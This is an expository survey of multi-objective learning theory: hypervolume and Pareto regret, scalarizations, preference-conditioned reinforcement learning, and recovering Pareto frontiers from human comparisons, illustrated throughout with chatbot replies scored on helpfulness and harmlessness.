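Experiments support the method more modestly. On pairs of standard test functions with 8 to 24 settings, random hypervolume directions did slightly better than random weighted sums, but the difference was hard to see when the frontier was nearly convex.

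### How quickly T options can fill the frontier

Golovin and Zhang's bound, which falls roughly as 1/√T for any number of objectives, can't hold in general, because T options can cover only part of a large frontier. On the flat frontier with k objectives, even the best T options leave a hypervolume gap of order T^(−1/(k−1)). With four objectives that is T^(−1/3), which shrinks more slowly than 1/√T. The proof bounds how much each option loses in the direction for which the learner chose it, but the hypervolume gap also depends on directions that the learner never drew.

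Zhang, in *Optimal Scalarizations for Sublinear Hypervolume Regret*, studies this missing part by assuming that the learner already knows the frontier and only has to select T options from it. The abstract gives a rate of T^(−1/k) for random hypervolume directions, although the formal theorem has the slower rate T^(−1/(k+1)). For a bandit problem in which scores depend linearly on d features, noise adds a second term, and the total is of order

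d/√T + T^(−1/k).

The first term comes from estimating the scores, and the second comes from covering the frontier. With more than two objectives, the second term eventually dominates.

Zhang also claims that no algorithm can beat T^(−1/k), but a two-objective example contradicts this. If 99 options are spaced evenly along the straight frontier from (0, 1) to (1, 0), they dominate an area of 0.495 out of 0.5. In general, T options leave a gap of 1/(2(T + 1)), which shrinks like 1/T, much faster than the claimed limit of 1/√T. The band argument from earlier gives a gap of at most order T^(−1/(k−1)) on any frontier, so the gap can shrink faster than Zhang's limit for every k. The practical conclusion hardly changes, because halving the gap still takes about 16 times as many options with five objectives and 512 times as many with ten.

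A hypervolume gap of zero means that the learner has found the whole frontier, but a small gap can still leave a frontier point far from every returned option. If there are k objectives and some frontier point is more than h better than every returned option on at least one of them, the gap is at least hᵏ. With five objectives and a gap of 0.01, h can therefore be as large as about 0.4.

In Zhang's experiments with three objectives, weighted sums filled the frontier more slowly than the nonlinear scalarizations, even on convex frontiers. Of the two nonlinear methods, hypervolume directions usually did better on concave frontiers, while Tchebycheff scalarization was faster on some convex ones.

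### One requested trade-off at a time

In reinforcement learning, each option is a policy, which the learner evaluates by acting. Shi distinguishes hypervolume, which measures progress on the whole frontier, from *scalarized regret*, which measures the loss under one stated preference. Guarantees on scalarized regret can be much easier to obtain.

Wu, Braverman and Yang (2020), in *Accommodating Picky Customers*, consider a learner that receives new weights at the start of every episode. The weights may come from an adversary who tries to make learning as hard as possible. The learner knows the reward functions, but has to discover how its actions change the state of the world. With k objectives, S states, A actions, H steps per episode and T episodes, its total regret is at most of order

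√(min(k, S) · H²SAT),

apart from logarithmic factors and a term that matters mainly at the start.

To keep the average regret the same while going from two objectives to eight, the learner needs at most about four times as many episodes. With the same change, a cover with a tolerance of 0.1 could grow from 10 options to 10 million. The learner avoids this growth because it learns how its environment works and calculates a policy for each new set of weights, instead of producing a cover. Its regret can be low even if it knows little about parts of the frontier that no weights have selected so far.

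The guarantee covers only the weighted total, so when two options tie, as B and D do at equal weights, the learner may return either with no regret.

Zhang, Xiong and Zhang (2026), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Using Routed Ensembles and Trajectory Attribution*, examine how much the objectives conflict. They assume that a small number K of *basis policies* can be mixed to match the best policy for any weights. Their *conflict coefficient*, Γ, measures how differently these policies behave by comparing how often each one visits each situation and takes each action there with the average for all K. Γ is 0 if the policies behave identically and K − 1 if they never do the same thing in the same situation.

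Their regret bound is of order

H √(C(1 + Γ)T),

again ignoring logarithms, where C measures how hard it is to explore the situations that different policies reach. The number of objectives doesn't appear directly. Ten objectives that all favour the same behaviour give Γ = 0, while two that require completely different behaviour give Γ = 1 and double the number of episodes needed for a given average regret. The promise again concerns the weights requested in each episode. It also relies on continued exploration of every basis policy.

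A practical version, *routed ensembles*, keeps a small set of policies and repeats three steps:

1. Estimate how well each policy would do on each recorded run, given the weights for that run.
2. Send the run to the policy with the highest estimate.
3. Train each policy only on the runs it received.

This stops data collected for one trade-off from degrading a policy meant for another. At deployment, it is enough to choose the single best policy in the set, because no mixture of the policies can have a higher weighted total.

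On ten robot-manipulation tasks, routed ensembles succeeded 85.6% of the time, compared with 82.0% for the best competing method and 81.3% for assigning runs to policies at random. They also had the highest hypervolume on three simulated walking and running robots. The gains in language-model training were smaller. On one dataset of human ratings, hypervolume rose from 0.51 to 0.54 for one model and from 0.34 to 0.35 for another. Random assignment also reached 0.35 for the second model.

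The evidence for the theory is mixed. When Zhang and colleagues moved two goals further apart, Γ rose from 0.74 to 1.00 and the reduction in regret from routing grew from about 6 to 36. The bound rises by only 7% over that range, so it explains little of the sixfold increase. The basis-policy assumption also holds only approximately. On a simulated hopping robot, the average error in matching the best policies was 0.443 with three basis policies and still 0.231 with fifteen.

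### Exploring before anyone gives weights

A learner that explores again for every request may repeat a lot of work. Wu, Braverman and Yang therefore also study *preference-free exploration*, in which the learner collects all its data before it receives any weights. With on the order of min(k, S) · H³SA/ε² episodes, it can compute a policy within ε of the best weighted total for any weights it receives later.

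Qiu and colleagues extend this to Tchebycheff scalarization, which minimises the largest weighted shortfall from an ideal point. Unlike Wu, Braverman and Yang, they don't assume that the learner knows the rewards, so it explores wherever it is uncertain about either the rewards or the effects of its actions. They give two guarantees:

- For one set of weights known in advance, the learner gets within ε of the smallest possible weighted shortfall after a number of episodes of order 1/ε².
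- If it explores first, a number of episodes of the same order is enough for any weights that users choose afterwards, with no more exploration.

The second guarantee covers the whole frontier indirectly. Every Pareto optimal policy minimises the Tchebycheff objective for some weights, so a user can steer towards any part of the frontier by choosing the weights. The learner stores data and uses it to compute each policy on request. Showing all the trade-offs at once can again require a number of policies that grows exponentially with the number of objectives.

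The tolerance ε applies after the objectives are weighted, so the guarantee is weaker for an objective with a small weight. With ε = 0.01 and a weight of 0.05 on harmlessness, the policy's harmlessness could be up to 0.01/0.05 = 0.2 lower than at the exact optimum.

### Even weights and uneven trade-offs

To produce a set of policies, a developer must choose which weights to use. Evenly spaced weights, the obvious choice, can leave most of the frontier with almost no policies.

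Suppose a chatbot can give only replies A and D from the earlier example, and a developer trains it to maximise the weighted sum of helpfulness and harmlessness. Training also includes a penalty, of strength 0.1, for moving away from a starting model that gives each reply half the time. At a weight of w on helpfulness, A's total exceeds D's by 1.3w − 0.7. With this kind of penalty (a KL penalty, common in language-model training), the best policy gives A with probability

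1 / (1 + exp(−(1.3w − 0.7)/0.1)).

Five evenly spaced weights have the following results.

| Weight on helpfulness | Probability of A | Average helpfulness | Average harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| 0.25 | 0.023 | 0.31 | 0.88 |
| 0.50 | 0.378 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| 0.75 | 0.940 | 0.86 | 0.24 |
| 1 | 0.998 | 0.90 | 0.20 |

The two middle steps cover 92% of the distance between the ends, so the first two policies are almost the same, and so are the last two. To get policies that give A 25%, 50% and 75% of the time, the developer would need weights of about 0.45, 0.54 and 0.62.

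Jiang, Huang and Chen (2026), in *SURF*, correct for this by measuring how fast the scores move as the weight changes. For a problem like this one, with a finite list of replies and a penalty of strength β, they derive the speed

(1/β) √(w² + (1 − w)²) · Var(r₁ − r₂).

The last factor is the variance of the difference between a reply's two scores when replies are drawn from the policy for weight w. The formula counts the penalty as part of each objective. In the example, the speed at w = 0.5 is about 180 times the speed at w = 0. The developer can add up the speed from 0 to w to get the distance travelled along the frontier, then choose the weights that divide the total distance equally. If the scores come from ratings, the error in this calculation shrinks as one over the square root of the number of ratings.

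Most problems have no such formula, so SURF estimates the distances as it goes. It starts with evenly spaced weights and partly trains one policy for each. It then measures the distances between neighbouring policies' scores, shifts the weights towards the large gaps, and continues training from the existing policies. For two objectives, under convexity and smoothness conditions, each iteration multiplies the error in the estimated distances by at most 1 − α/4, apart from a remaining error of order 1/N², where N is the number of gaps between policies. The parameter α, which is at most 0.5, controls how much each new estimate replaces the old one. With α = 0.3, 30 iterations reduce the initial error to about a tenth.

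This guarantee covers the whole frontier, but it concerns how evenly solutions are spaced and works best where training is reliable. On Deep Sea Treasure, a test problem that trades the value of treasure against travel time, evenly spaced weights left the largest gap between neighbouring solutions 17 times the smallest. SURF reduced this ratio to 1.45 and doubled the hypervolume. A method that merges trained models had a ratio of 1.04, but its solutions lay below the frontier, so even spacing alone does not show that solutions are good.

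Jiang and colleagues also trained a small language model to summarise Reddit posts, with summary quality and factual accuracy as the objectives. The ratio fell from 5.9 to 2.9, but SURF's figure had a standard deviation of 5.4. A steadier measure, the standard deviation of the gaps divided by their average, fell from 0.65 to 0.30.

Whether the policies are evenly spaced also depends on the units. If the developer measured harmlessness from 0 to 100 and helpfulness from 0 to 1, SURF would space the policies almost entirely by harmlessness.

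### Dividing the frontier into regions

A developer who wants to know how much of the frontier is still missing can divide score space into regions and search them one by one. *Divide and Conquer* (Röpke et al., 2024) does this for reinforcement learning. Its algorithm repeatedly picks a target point and uses a single-objective solver to find a Pareto optimal policy that improves on it. Each policy found rules out two regions. It dominates everything in the first, and the second must be empty because any policy there would dominate a Pareto optimal one.

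The five replies show how this works. Suppose the learner has found A and D, the best replies on each objective, and then finds B. Any other undominated reply must lie in one of two rectangles:

- between D and B, with helpfulness from 0.3 to 0.7 and harmlessness from 0.5 to 0.9
- between B and A, with helpfulness from 0.7 to 0.9 and harmlessness from 0.2 to 0.5

The worst case is an undiscovered reply at (0.7, 0.9), the best corner of the first rectangle, which would be 0.4 better than B on harmlessness and 0.4 better than D on helpfulness. The learner's three replies are therefore guaranteed to cover the frontier to within 0.4. If the learner then finds C at (0.5, 0.6), the first rectangle splits into two smaller ones, and the bound drops to 0.2.

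This guarantee covers the whole frontier and gives an upper limit on the remaining error at every step, so the developer can stop once the limit is low enough. The argument uses only dominance, so the frontier doesn't have to be convex. But if the solver wrongly reports that a region contains no policy, the learner will discard that region and the limit will be too low. Deep reinforcement learning solvers can seldom rule out this mistake.

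## Pareto regret and what it shows about the frontier

A learner that tests replies on real users affects those users while it learns, so researchers also score the choices it makes along the way. The usual score is *Pareto regret*, which Drugan and Nowé introduced in 2013. It uses the margin by which an option is dominated, here called its *Pareto gap*: the smallest equal increase on all objectives that would make it undominated. For option a, the gap is

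max over b of min over j of (μⱼ(b) − μⱼ(a)),

or zero if that number is negative, where μⱼ(a) is a's true score on objective j. E's gap is still 0.1, but A, B, C and D now have gaps of zero because nothing dominates them. Pareto regret is the sum of the gaps of all the options the learner chose.

A learner that always chooses A has zero Pareto regret but never collects ratings of B, C or D, so low Pareto regret doesn't imply that the learner knows the frontier. Learning the frontier also doesn't have to cause much regret. Under the sampling shares that identify the five-reply frontier fastest, the learner spends most of its rounds on B and C, which add no regret, and only 13% on E. Its regret at the lower bound of 694 rounds is therefore about 9.

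Ties weaken the measure further. F has a gap of zero because it ties with A on helpfulness, even though A dominates it. Guan and Xu (2026) point out in *The Role of Coordinates in Pareto Regret for Adversarial Multi-Objective Bandits* that if all options always tie on one objective, every learner has zero Pareto regret. For example, adding a grammar rating on which all five replies scored 1 would reduce E's gap to zero without improving E.

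### Fairness across the frontier

Drugan and Nowé's own algorithm, Pareto UCB1, spreads its choices over the frontier instead of settling on A. In each round it adds an allowance for uncertainty to every average, finds the options that are undominated on these optimistic scores, and picks one of them at random. The variance of the number of times the learner chose each option on the frontier measures how even the spread is. Over 1,000 rounds, always choosing A gives a variance of 187,500, and choosing A, B, C and D 250 times each gives zero.

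Choosing all the replies equally often is not obviously fair to the people who receive them. A quarter of the time, a user who cares only about harmlessness still gets A, which scores 0.2 on that objective. Other measures therefore compare objectives instead of counting how often each reply is chosen. In 2017, Busa-Fekete and colleagues proposed using the generalized Gini index, which sorts the learner's average scores and gives the lower ones more weight. With weights of 2/3 on the lower score and 1/3 on the higher one, A gets 0.43 and B gets 0.57, the highest of any single reply. Choosing B three quarters of the time and D the rest does better, because it averages 0.6 on both objectives.

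A simpler measure, *max-min regret*, uses only each reply's lowest score. The best lowest score is 0.5, which B and C share. A's lowest score is 0.2, so each choice of A adds 0.3 to the regret. E adds only 0.1, so by this measure E is fairer than A, even though E is dominated and A is not. A learner that always chooses B has no max-min regret but learns nothing about A or D, so low max-min regret doesn't show that the learner has found the frontier either.

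### How one easy objective keeps regret low

*Are Stochastic Multi-objective Bandits Harder than Single-objective Bandits?* proves that Pareto regret need not grow with the number of objectives. On each objective, the best option has some lead over the second best. In the example, A leads B by 0.2 on helpfulness and D leads C by 0.3 on harmlessness, so the largest lead, written g†, is 0.3. An option that is strictly best on one objective is always undominated, so the learner can stop exploring once it has found one.

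The procedure tries every option once and then repeats these steps:

1. For each objective, find the two options with the highest upper confidence limits.
2. If the leader's lower limit is above the runner-up's upper limit on some objective, choose that leader in all remaining rounds.
3. Otherwise, take the objective whose two candidates have the widest intervals in total, and try whichever of the two has fewer ratings.

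The intervals have a half-width of √(2 log T/N), where T is the total number of rounds and N is the number of ratings so far. When T is one million, D and C need about 1,230 ratings each before their intervals separate, while A and B need about 2,760 each. So the learner would probably settle on D, the least helpful reply, and never learn anything more about the others.

Before the learner commits, each choice costs at most about the width of the chosen option's interval. It commits once the widths fall to roughly g†, which takes on the order of log T/g†² ratings per option. Adding up the costs gives a bound of

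64K log T/g†,

where K is the number of options, plus small terms. The number of objectives appears only in a term that shrinks as 1/T². No algorithm that performs reasonably on every problem can improve the order of this bound in general. If all the objectives are copies of one another, Pareto regret is the same as ordinary regret on one objective, for which a matching lower bound exists.

The older bound for Pareto UCB1 is sometimes tighter than the new one. For the five replies over a million rounds, the older bound is about 1,150 and the new bound is about 14,700. The older bound is smaller here because it adds up log T/gap over the dominated options, and E is the only one. The new bound is better when many dominated options lie close to the frontier. It gives no guarantee when g† is zero, which happens when the top two options tie on every objective.

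The experiments used music genres from Spotify, with six objectives such as popularity and danceability, and videos from the KuaiRec dataset, with the watching habits of 26 groups of users as objectives. Each test had ten options and ran for a million rounds. On the Spotify problems with many tempting but dominated options, the new method's average Pareto regret was 3, compared with 338 for the best competing method and 2,585 for Pareto UCB1. On two of the three groups of KuaiRec problems, the best competing method's regret was no more than twice the new method's. The new method had a tuned confidence setting, while the others used the settings recommended in their original papers.

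All the methods ended on an undominated option in at least 95% of runs, so the new method's main advantage was that it incurred less Pareto regret while exploring. The new method had the lowest max-min regret in three of the six groups of problems. In the other three, a method using a fixed set of weighted sums was fairer, despite much higher Pareto regret. The paper concludes that committing to one undominated option may reduce fairness, and that fairness needs a separate theory. The new method's fairness also varied a lot between runs, as one would expect if it depends on which objective happens to produce a clear winner first.

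### Scores that change between rounds

So far, each option's true scores have stayed fixed, but people's tastes and requests change. Xu and Klabjan (2023), in *Pareto Regret Analyses in Multi-objective Multi-armed Bandit*, let an adversary set the scores in every round. The usual frontier is then not clearly defined, because there are no fixed averages to compare. They instead add up what each option would have earned over all T rounds and take the frontier of these totals. Pareto regret becomes the smallest amount that must be added equally to the learner's total on every objective so that no single option's total dominates it.

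A frontier of totals can differ from the frontier in every round. Suppose P's scores alternate between two values and Q's stay the same.

| Option | Odd rounds | Even rounds | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | (0.9, 0.1) | (0.1, 0.9) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| Q | (0.6, 0.6) | (0.6, 0.6) | (0.6, 0.6) |

Neither P nor Q dominates the other in any round, but Q dominates P overall. A lasting change in preferences causes a worse problem. Suppose R scores 0.9 on both objectives in the first half of the rounds and 0.1 in the second, while S does the reverse. Their totals are equal, so both are on the frontier. A learner that chooses R throughout has zero Pareto regret, even though S beats R by 0.8 on both objectives in the second half. Pareto regret compares the learner only with choosing the same option in every round, so a low value doesn't show that the learner has kept up with people's current preferences.

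Xu and Klabjan prove that Pareto regret is never more than ordinary regret on any one objective. If some option's total beats the learner's by 50 on every objective, the learner's regret on helpfulness alone is at least 50. The learner can therefore pick any objective in advance and run a standard single-objective algorithm on it. This keeps Pareto regret to order √T when an adversary sets the scores and log T when the averages are fixed, and both orders match lower bounds. If the learner doesn't know which case it faces, another algorithm achieves √T in the first and (log T)² in the second.

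Algorithms designed for fixed averages can fail badly here. In another of Xu and Klabjan's results, an attacker who knows the algorithm secretly lowers the ratings the learner receives, to make it choose an option that every other option dominates. Pareto UCB then chooses that option in all but about log T rounds, so its regret grows in proportion to T, even though the total amount the attacker subtracts grows only as log T.

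#### Settings that vary continuously

*Multi-Objective Online Learning* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) studies learners that choose from a continuous range and face new convex losses in each round. It first shows why adding up the gap in each round doesn't work. Suppose the learner chooses x between −2 and 2, and the loss on every objective alternates between x and −x. Over an even number of rounds, T, the losses cancel, so every fixed choice is equally good. But a learner that always chooses x = 1 has a gap of 3 in half the rounds and 1 in the other half, which adds up to 2T. A gap can't be negative, so good rounds never make up for bad ones. Comparing totals, as Xu and Klabjan do, avoids this problem.

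The *min-norm* method, a standard way of combining objectives, can also fail when the losses change. It weights the objectives' gradients so that the combined gradient is as short as possible. With fixed convex losses, following this gradient improves every objective at once until the learner reaches a Pareto optimal setting. Jiang and colleagues give a two-objective example of the failure. In odd rounds, the first objective pulls the learner towards (−2, −1) and the second towards (0, 1). In even rounds, the first pulls towards (0, 1) and the second towards (2, −1). The best overall trade-offs lie on the horizontal axis. In every round, the min-norm method gives most of the weight to whichever objective is pulling towards (0, 1), so the learner moves steadily away from the axis and its regret grows in proportion to T.

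Jiang and colleagues' remedy adds a penalty for moving the weights away from preset values. Combined with online mirror descent, a standard method for taking small, stable steps as losses arrive, the penalty keeps regret to order √T. Learning with fixed weights, or on one objective alone, also keeps this regret low. They attribute this to Pareto optimality itself, not to a fault in their definition.

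#### Whether an easy objective still helps

When each option's average scores are fixed, a clear winner on one objective makes Pareto regret small. Guan and Xu ask whether an easy objective, meaning one on which some option scores close to 1 in nearly every round, also helps when an adversary sets the scores. It reduces regret in single-objective problems, but with two or more objectives it doesn't reduce worst-case regret if the learner doesn't know which objective is easy.

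Let U be the highest total that any option earns on any objective. For four or more options, the best guarantee any learner can give is of order

min(U, √(KU)).

When some option scores 1 on an objective in every round, U equals T, and the guarantee is no better than without an easy objective. If the learner were told which objective this was, it could keep the regret to at most K − 1 by discarding each option that scored below 1 on it.

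A learner can achieve the best order of Pareto regret by choosing any one objective beforehand and running a suitable algorithm on it, without looking at the scores on the others. It therefore needs no data on the trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness. The proven constant is also large when U is unknown. For five options and a million rounds, the bound on total Pareto regret is about 224,000, or 0.22 per round on a scale from 0 to 1.

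### Dominated choices and possible worlds

Pareto regret adds very little for a choice that is dominated by a tiny margin. Elahi, Kocaoglu and Ghasemi (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Analysis of Multi-Objective Bandits*, compare it with *Pareto-violation regret*, which adds 1 for every dominated choice, whatever the gap. Choosing E adds 0.1 to Pareto regret and 1 to Pareto-violation regret, while choosing F adds 0 and 1. Their learner is Bayesian, so it starts with a probability for each possible table of scores and revises these probabilities after every rating.

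When two options are nearly tied, a learner can make many dominated choices while the summed gaps stay small. Suppose one option always scores 0.5 on both objectives, and another averages either 0.49 or 0.51 on both. In either case, one option dominates the other by 0.01. The difficulty depends on κ, which measures how much the predicted ratings differ between the competing Pareto sets and is 0.0002 here. Elahi and colleagues' lower bound on the average number of dominated choices is min(T, 1/κ)/32, where T is the number of rounds. Over 5,000 rounds, any learner therefore makes at least about 156 dominated choices on average, which add only 1.6 to the summed gaps.

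For violations, the learner only has to identify the Pareto set, but an example with two possible worlds shows that this is not always enough for gaps.

| Option | World 1 | World 2 | Average if equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | (1, 3) | (3, 1) | (2, 2) |
| Second | (3, 1) | (1, 3) | (2, 2) |
| Third | (2.2, 2.2) | (2.2, 2.2) | (2.2, 2.2) |

All three options are undominated in both worlds, so the learner already knows the Pareto set for certain. But on the average scores, the third option dominates the other two by 0.2. It still dominates them whenever the probability of world 1 is between 0.4 and 0.6. This can't happen with a single objective, because an option that is best in every world is also best on average. With two objectives, the first option is undominated for a different reason in each world, and neither reason holds for the average scores.

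The right calculation depends on when someone has to choose. A user who must choose now and cares about expected scores should take the third option, since it is better on both objectives. A learner that will later find out which world it is in should keep all three, because the first option may turn out to suit someone who cares mostly about one objective. The learner should therefore compute the Pareto set separately in each plausible world rather than from its average estimates.

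One of Elahi and colleagues' algorithms achieves low Pareto regret and learns the frontier in the same run. In each round it draws one plausible table of scores at random, finds the undominated options in that table, and picks one of them at random, so any option that might be undominated keeps getting some ratings. For several standard models with bounded scores, its Pareto regret grows at a rate close to √T, and the probability it assigns to the true Pareto set approaches 1.

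One experiment had five options scored on two objectives. The first scored 1 on one objective and 0 on the other, the second did the reverse, the third scored 0.4 on both, and the last two each scored 0.3 on one objective and 0.1 on the other. The first three options are undominated, but no weighted sum of the two objectives ranks the third highest, and a learner that follows one objective would favour one of the first two. If a later rule required at least 0.3 on both objectives, only the third would qualify. The set the algorithm drew matched the true Pareto set in about 98% of the first 5,000 rounds. On two randomly generated problems, it matched in about 90% of the first 20,000 rounds.

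The guarantee holds on average over problems drawn from the learner's starting probabilities. Near-ties are rare in the models Elahi and colleagues consider, so the guarantee can hold even though exact identification still takes many rounds when one occurs.

### Regret under a user's own weights

A user who gives helpfulness a weight of 0.2 values D at 0.78 and A at 0.34. A learner that always sends her A has zero Pareto regret, but each time she gets 0.44 less value than D would give her. In *Provably Efficient Multi-Objective Bandit Algorithms under Preference-Centric Customization*, Cao, Shi and Shroff (2025) therefore measure regret by the user's weighted total. They prove that if the undominated options conflict, any algorithm that ignores the weights has regret proportional to the number of rounds, T, for some users.

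In the model, the weights vary randomly from round to round around a fixed average. For K options and D objectives, the guarantees depend on what the learner observes.

| What the learner sees | Order of regret |
|---|---|
| the weights, before choosing | K log T |
| the weights, after choosing | K log T + KD² |
| only the scores and an overall rating | D√T, after an initial period and apart from logarithmic factors |

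The first two rows leave out factors for the size of the weights and for how close the options' weighted totals are. Learning the weights after each choice adds only a constant, because the learner sees them whichever option it picks and so has to explore only to learn the scores.

Learning is harder when the user's weights are hidden. A hotel guest might rate the price, the location and the stay as a whole without saying how much price and location matter to her. The learner can estimate the weights by regression, since the overall rating is the weighted sum of the separate scores. However, the scores multiply any random variation in the weights, so options with high scores, which may be the best ones for the user, give noisier information about the weights. In Cao and colleagues' example, an option averaging 0.2 on both objectives gives a more accurate estimate of the weights than one averaging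 0.8.

Their algorithm corrects for this by giving high-scoring observations less influence in the regression. It also adds two bonuses when choosing an option, one for uncertainty about the option's scores and one for how much the choice could reveal about the weights. In simulations of 5,000 rounds, the regret of the algorithms that ignored the weights grew linearly, while Cao and colleagues' algorithms did much better.

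The theorems measure regret against the single option that is best for the average weights. That suits one user whose weights fluctuate, but it can hide a conflict between users. If half of them care only about helpfulness and half only about harmlessness, the average weights are equal, and sending everyone B counts as zero regret. The two groups then get 0.7 and 0.5, although each could get 0.9, one from A and the other from D. To measure regret by each user's own weights, the learner has to keep a separate estimate for each user or group. Even then, it only has to find the options that are best for its current users' weights, and these never include C because no weighted sum selects it.

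## Learning the frontier from human comparisons

Most learners described so far received scores. People often find it easier to say which of two options is better than to score each one, so much human feedback consists of comparisons. An answer like "A is better than B" gives only an order, so the learner has to infer scores from many such answers. Sometimes several tables of scores fit the answers equally well but have different frontiers. How often this happens depends on the question the person answered.

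### The Bradley–Terry model

The standard model of comparisons comes from a 1952 paper by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. It gives each option a utility u and sets the probability that a person prefers option i to option j at

1 / (1 + exp(−(uᵢ − uⱼ)/λ)),

where λ measures how noisy the answers are.

Suppose users compare the five replies on helpfulness alone, and λ is 0.2. A leads B by 0.2, so they prefer A with probability 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or about 73%. A leads D by 0.6, so they prefer A to D about 95% of the time. The learner reverses this calculation. If 73% of answers favour A over B, the log-odds are about 1, so A's lead is about λ.

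Comparisons leave each objective's zero point and unit undetermined, as with the utilities in Harsanyi's theorem. Dominance doesn't depend on either, since it uses only the order of the options on each objective. Weighted sums, hypervolume and tolerances such as ε = 0.1 all depend on the units.

Near-ties take many comparisons to resolve here too. C leads B by 0.1 on harmlessness, so people would pick C about 62% of the time. By the lower bound for finite lists, a learner needs about 88 such comparisons on average to establish C's lead with a 5% error rate.

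The model gives each reply a single utility. If users judge the replies overall and choose A over D half the time, the model gives A and D the same utility, just as it would for two copies of one reply. Learning the frontier therefore requires a more informative question or a stronger assumption.

### One comparison for each objective

The most direct approach is to ask separately which option is more helpful and which is more harmless. *Preferential Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization* (Astudillo, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduces *dueling scalarized Thompson sampling*, a learner that asks for a separate comparison on each objective. One example is an exoskeleton, a wearable robot that helps someone walk, where the user wants comfort and the technician wants low energy consumption.

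The learner fits a Gaussian process to each objective, as ε-PAL does, but from comparisons instead of scores. Each round has five steps:

1. Update the model of every objective with the answers so far.
2. Draw a random set of weights.
3. Draw two random tables of scores that are plausible given the answers.
4. In each table, find the design with the highest scalarized score under those weights.
5. Show the person both designs and ask which is better on each objective.

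For scores yⱼ and weights θⱼ, the scalarized score is

minⱼ θⱼyⱼ + ρ Σⱼ θⱼyⱼ,

where ρ is a small positive number that breaks ties. This is a variant of the Tchebycheff scalarization, so it can select C, as it does with weights of 0.55 on helpfulness and 0.45 on harmlessness.

At a weight of 0.75 on helpfulness, the formula selects D, the least helpful reply, because the large weight makes a low helpfulness score count as adequate. The weights therefore do not express importance in the usual way. This does no harm in a method that draws its weights at random, but it might surprise a user who set them by hand.

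Astudillo and colleagues prove that a modified version eventually finds the Pareto set when there is a finite list of designs and each question includes two of them. In each round, with some fixed probability, the modified learner replaces the second design with a reference design that never changes. The probability it assigns to each design being Pareto optimal then converges to 1 if the design is Pareto optimal and to 0 if it isn't.

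This guarantee includes no convergence rate, so it can't be used to work out how many rounds are enough for a given accuracy. There is also no regret bound, and according to Astudillo and colleagues, nobody had one for this family of methods even with a single objective. Still, even eventual convergence isn't automatic, since they show that a competing method, which picks designs by their expected gain in hypervolume, can fail to converge however long it runs.

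In simulations of six problems, including exoskeleton and self-driving tasks, the new method did best overall against five alternatives. The score was the hypervolume of all the designs a method had shown, so a method got credit for showing a good design even if the answers didn't establish that the design was good.

For a finite list, separate comparisons on each objective are enough to find the Pareto set, because they reveal the order on each objective. They require one answer per objective for every pair, and someone has to list the objectives beforehand. The person making the comparisons also has to judge helpfulness without being swayed by harmlessness, which is an assumption behind modeling errors on different objectives as independent.

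### Comparisons under stated weights

Another approach is to tell the person how much each objective should count. In *Preference-based Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Mu, Luan and Jia, 2025), a teacher sees two segments of behaviour and a set of weights, and says which segment, if either, is better under those weights.

Changing the weights reveals the trade-off between A and B. A teacher should prefer A when helpfulness has a weight of 0.7, and B when it has a weight of 0.55. The preference switches at 0.6, where 0.6 times A's lead on helpfulness equals 0.4 times B's lead on harmlessness, so B's lead is 1.5 times A's.

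Mu and colleagues claim that such answers are enough to obtain the whole frontier. Their first procedure, for convex frontiers, goes through a grid of weights and keeps every policy that no other policy beats. Their second is for frontiers of any shape. It puts all the weight on one objective at a time, which amounts to asking for one comparison per objective, and keeps each policy that no other policy beats on every objective.

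Both claims assume a perfect teacher, who can compare any two segments under any weights and always answers correctly. The answers must be transitive and stay the same over time. The theorems don't model mistakes, so they don't show how many noisy answers would be enough. The procedures also go through the policies one by one, which is possible only for a finite list.

Even with a perfect teacher, there are gaps in the argument:

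- Ties let dominated options in. Both procedures keep reply F, which is only weakly Pareto optimal because it ties with A on helpfulness.
- Short segments can mislead. The proof needs segments long enough that later rewards can't reverse the comparison. With the discount factor of 0.99 used in the experiments, rewards of at most 1 per step and a difference of 1 between the segments' totals, the formula requires 528 steps. The experiments used segments of 3 to 10 steps, though in one task that covered the whole episode.
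- The teacher compares individual segments, while the frontier concerns average results. If outcomes are partly random, a good policy can produce a bad segment.

In practice, Mu and colleagues allow for noise by applying the Bradley–Terry model to the weighted totals. They train a reward model with one output per objective, then train a policy on those rewards. The policy takes the weights as input, so the user can change the trade-off without retraining.

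In the experiments, a program rather than people answered the comparisons, using the true rewards. In each feedback session, it compared 300 pairs of segments under 10 sets of weights, giving 3,000 answers. The baseline was the same learning algorithm trained directly on the true rewards. On two of three standard tasks, the new method matched the baseline in average weighted total. Its hypervolume was higher than the baseline's on one task, where the objectives were six nutrients, and lower on another, where rewards were rare.

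On simulated energy storage and motorway driving, the new method achieved a higher average total than training on the true rewards. The program's answers came from those same rewards, so they can't have contained extra information about the task. The learned rewards may have been easier to optimise.

Human teachers would face a harder task than the program. Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, object that the method requires people to quantify each objective before combining them. A weight of 0.7 on helpfulness has no definite meaning until the teacher and the learner agree on units. The task is demanding because the teacher must supply information that an ordinary comparison lacks.

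### One overall comparison with hidden weights

It is much easier for people to say which option they prefer overall. Cherukuri and Lala (2025), in *Learning Pareto-Optimal Rewards from Noisy Preferences*, assume that a person silently applies weights w to the scores and answers according to the Bradley–Terry model. With d objectives, they claim that

N of order d log(1/δ)/ε²

comparisons are enough to approximate the Pareto frontier to within ε, with probability at least 1 − δ. They also claim that every method needs at least on the order of d/ε².

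It matters whether these comparisons make the objectives *identifiable*, meaning that unlimited data would determine them. Suppose a user weights the objectives equally and compares the five replies. The last column shows different scores with the same totals.

| Reply | True scores | Total at equal weights | Alternative scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.9, 0.2) | 0.55 | (0.55, 0.55) |
| B | (0.7, 0.5) | 0.60 | (0.60, 0.60) |
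| C | (0.5, 0.6) | 0.55 | (0.55, 0.55) |
| D | (0.3, 0.9) | 0.60 | (0.60, 0.60) |
| E | (0.4, 0.4) | 0.40 | (0.40, 0.40) |

Both tables predict the same answer to every question, so more answers from this user would never show which table is right. In the true table, A, B, C and D are undominated, but in the alternative only B and D are.

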